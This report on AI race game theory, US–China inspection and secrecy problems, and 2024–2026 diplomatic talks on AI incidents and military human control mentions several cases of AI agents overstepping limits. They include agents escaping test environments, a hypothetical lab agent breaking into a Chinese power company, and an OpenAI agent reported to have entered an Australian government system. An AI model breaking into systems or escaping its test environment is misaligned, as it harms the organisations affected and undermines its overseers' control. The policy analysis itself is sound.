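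If two teams know each other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead. This is the highest safety level at which the other team has nothing to gain by cutting its own safety further to overtake. When e is 1, the leader accepts a 20% chance of disaster if it is 0.8 ahead and an 80% chance if it is only 0.2 ahead.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. A strong team expects to win anyway and can afford to be careful. If teams don't even know their own capability, both choose s = μ/(2e), with the same maximum. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

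| Enmity e | Capability range μ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the middle row, learning about the rival raises the risk from 33% to 42%. When capabilities are secret, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, which is fairly unlikely, but when capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the teams are close in capability. In the bottom row, the teams mind losing less, and learning about the rival makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging projects, as well as being careful about what teams know.

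### When openness makes a race safer

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. The leading team wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where a higher m makes a small lead more decisive. With a lead of 0.2, it wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

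When m is low, cutting safety does little to improve a country's chances, so even close rivals have less reason to do it. Countries that discover they are far apart also compete less. In the paper's main numerical example, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. The threshold depends on the values chosen for enmity and the range of capabilities.

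Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles, compared with its own 40. Reliable information might have prevented some of this build-up. In the satellite race, by contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite programme low priority, sped it up, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

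The cases illustrate the theory but barely test it, because they were chosen to fit it and nobody can measure m directly. The missile race also involved a deliberate bluff, so it shows the danger of false information as much as of secrecy.

The same uncertainty affects AI. If a lead of a few months would let one country dominate the other, the two governments could make the race more dangerous by revealing that their best internal AI systems were equally good. If the loser could soon catch up, revealing this would probably calm them. But both models concern information about progress. A warning about a new way agents escape their test environments need not reveal how close the sender is to superintelligence, so neither model gives much reason to withhold it.

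Openness about progress becomes more valuable once rivals have agreed to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose internal abilities stay hidden until they release a product. The longer those abilities stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build by breaking the agreement before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat.

### Whether restraint serves each country's own interest

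Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

If both assumptions hold, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Rushing to finish it would leave less time to learn how to control the AI. Even if the project succeeded, whoever controlled the AI could overpower America's democratic institutions. Better security would give the rival more reason to attack, because it could no longer keep up by stealing the technology.

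In the paper's example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is the stag hunt from the two-lab game, with a larger reward for cooperating. Holding back is the better choice if a country is more than 11% confident that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could support an agreement.

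The strongest objection is that the conclusion holds only if a country gains little by racing alone. A government that trusts its engineers to control superintelligence may think that racing alone is worth much more than 2. If it is worth 9, the government needs 50% confidence in its rival. If it is worth more than 10, the government would rather race even if it were certain that the other country would hold back. The assumption that AI will give a sudden, decisive advantage may also be wrong. If AI improves armies gradually, a rival has less reason to launch a desperate attack, but the United States also has less reason to race.

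*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes the danger in the calculation. In its model, two countries each choose to race to superintelligence or to pause, which means proceeding slowly with full safety. A safe victory is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, a country gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both countries lose C. A country that races is more likely to win, but its AI then has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

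For two equally capable countries, the paper's formulas give the following thresholds for C:

| Situation | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), little technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice as much uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, each country wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. In the top row, a government that considers a catastrophe five times as bad as a victory is good would pause if it expected its rival to pause.

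A large lead can make agreement harder. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice, and the other numbers are the same as in the top row. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival races. Racing against a paused leader raises the rival's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

The 15% risk is the easiest assumption to challenge. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But governments act on their own beliefs, and Trump has called the danger a hoax. If a government thought racing carried only a 2% risk and brought the same gain in speed, the first threshold in the top row would rise from 1.6 to about 18.

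The paper argues that fear of losing control is growing, citing expert statements, polls and new safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 to 2025 and comes from Western countries. The model also represents each country as a single player that moves once, though an American president may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interest. It leaves out the problem of checking compliance.

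It also matters whether China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on such a race, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. However, Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. This is the company's plan rather than the government's, but Beijing could take it over.

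### Why inspection conflicts with secrecy

Suppose the two countries agree not to train models above a certain size, and Chinese inspectors visit an American data centre. To find out what the chips are doing, the inspectors need to know how many there are, how they are connected and which programs they run, but a thief would want the same information. Under the SL5 draft, foreign inspectors could not even enter the most sensitive rooms.

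Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this conflict is the main reason arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to rule out cheating, but letting them see too much can weaken the country they visit. The problem is worst for technologies that are used throughout the economy and whose military and civilian versions look alike.

Ordinary AI fits that description, so Katzke and Futerman expect attempts to control all of it to fail. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, because it would need huge data centres that satellites can see and because nobody depends on it yet. They suggest keeping those sites separate from computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn less about the military.

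But a project to build superintelligence may be hard to distinguish from a commercial one, because the general-purpose models that labs sell to businesses are also the ones they are trying to make superintelligent. A satellite can photograph a data centre without exposing anything inside, but the photograph won't show whether the chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

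A partial solution is to limit what inspectors can learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The country being photographed could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. A similarly limited device in a data centre might report only how much computing power a training run used. Bucknall and colleagues note that some designs would work without details of the chips.

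Each side would still have to trust the device. If the countries built it together, one of them might hide a backdoor that let it fake its own results. Publishing the design and paying people to find flaws would make a backdoor harder to hide. These verification methods are still at an early stage, so the two governments can't yet check whether the other is following an agreement to limit training without exposing some of what their labs are trying to protect.

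### What the official talks have produced

The two governments have mostly agreed to things that neither has to prove.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials hold a dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Washington to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents |
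| November 2026 | After a summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

The incident channel could be useful quickly. If an American lab's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think it was under attack, and a call from Washington could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. Suppose eight out of ten such intrusions are accidents and two are espionage. If Washington describes all ten as accidents, Beijing can't use the calls to distinguish the accidents from the espionage.

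Washington also can't report an accident it doesn't know about. Labs' reports to the US federal government are largely voluntary, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia, an American ally, that its agent had entered a government system. A channel between Washington and Beijing will therefore be slow unless labs report to their own governments first.

*Urgent* (2026), the announcement from Chinese state news agency Xinhua, did not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. It is also unclear whom each side should contact. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pointed out that most governments have no AI department to contact, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. Trade and finance officials have done much of the talking so far. The two sides discussed AI during economic and trade consultations just before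 the Washington summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

The leaders wanted different things from the talks. Xi stressed human control of AI, while Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Neither supported calls to slow development. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

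On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Sharing general testing practices would fit Bucknall and colleagues' advice, as long as the two sides did not share methods that reveal how to improve a model or build a weapon.

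Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

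VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. If an officer approves a target in two seconds because a computer suggested it, a human is only technically involved in the decision. The 2024 agreement is clearer because it covers one specific decision, but neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping either agreement.

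### The Paris Call and other wider efforts

Larger groups of countries have also tried to cooperate on AI safety. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta.

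The United States and China have both joined efforts that required them to disclose less. They were among 30 countries that contributed to the 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research on AI risks. A government gives away few secrets by helping to summarise published science, whereas an alert about a serious incident can embarrass a national champion or reveal what its newest model can do.

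The American government also stayed out of the Paris Call on principle. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. OpenAI and Anthropic can still send alerts under the Paris Call without their government. Those alerts could help France or Canada after an accident with an American model, but China, which didn't sign, would still depend on hearing from Washington.
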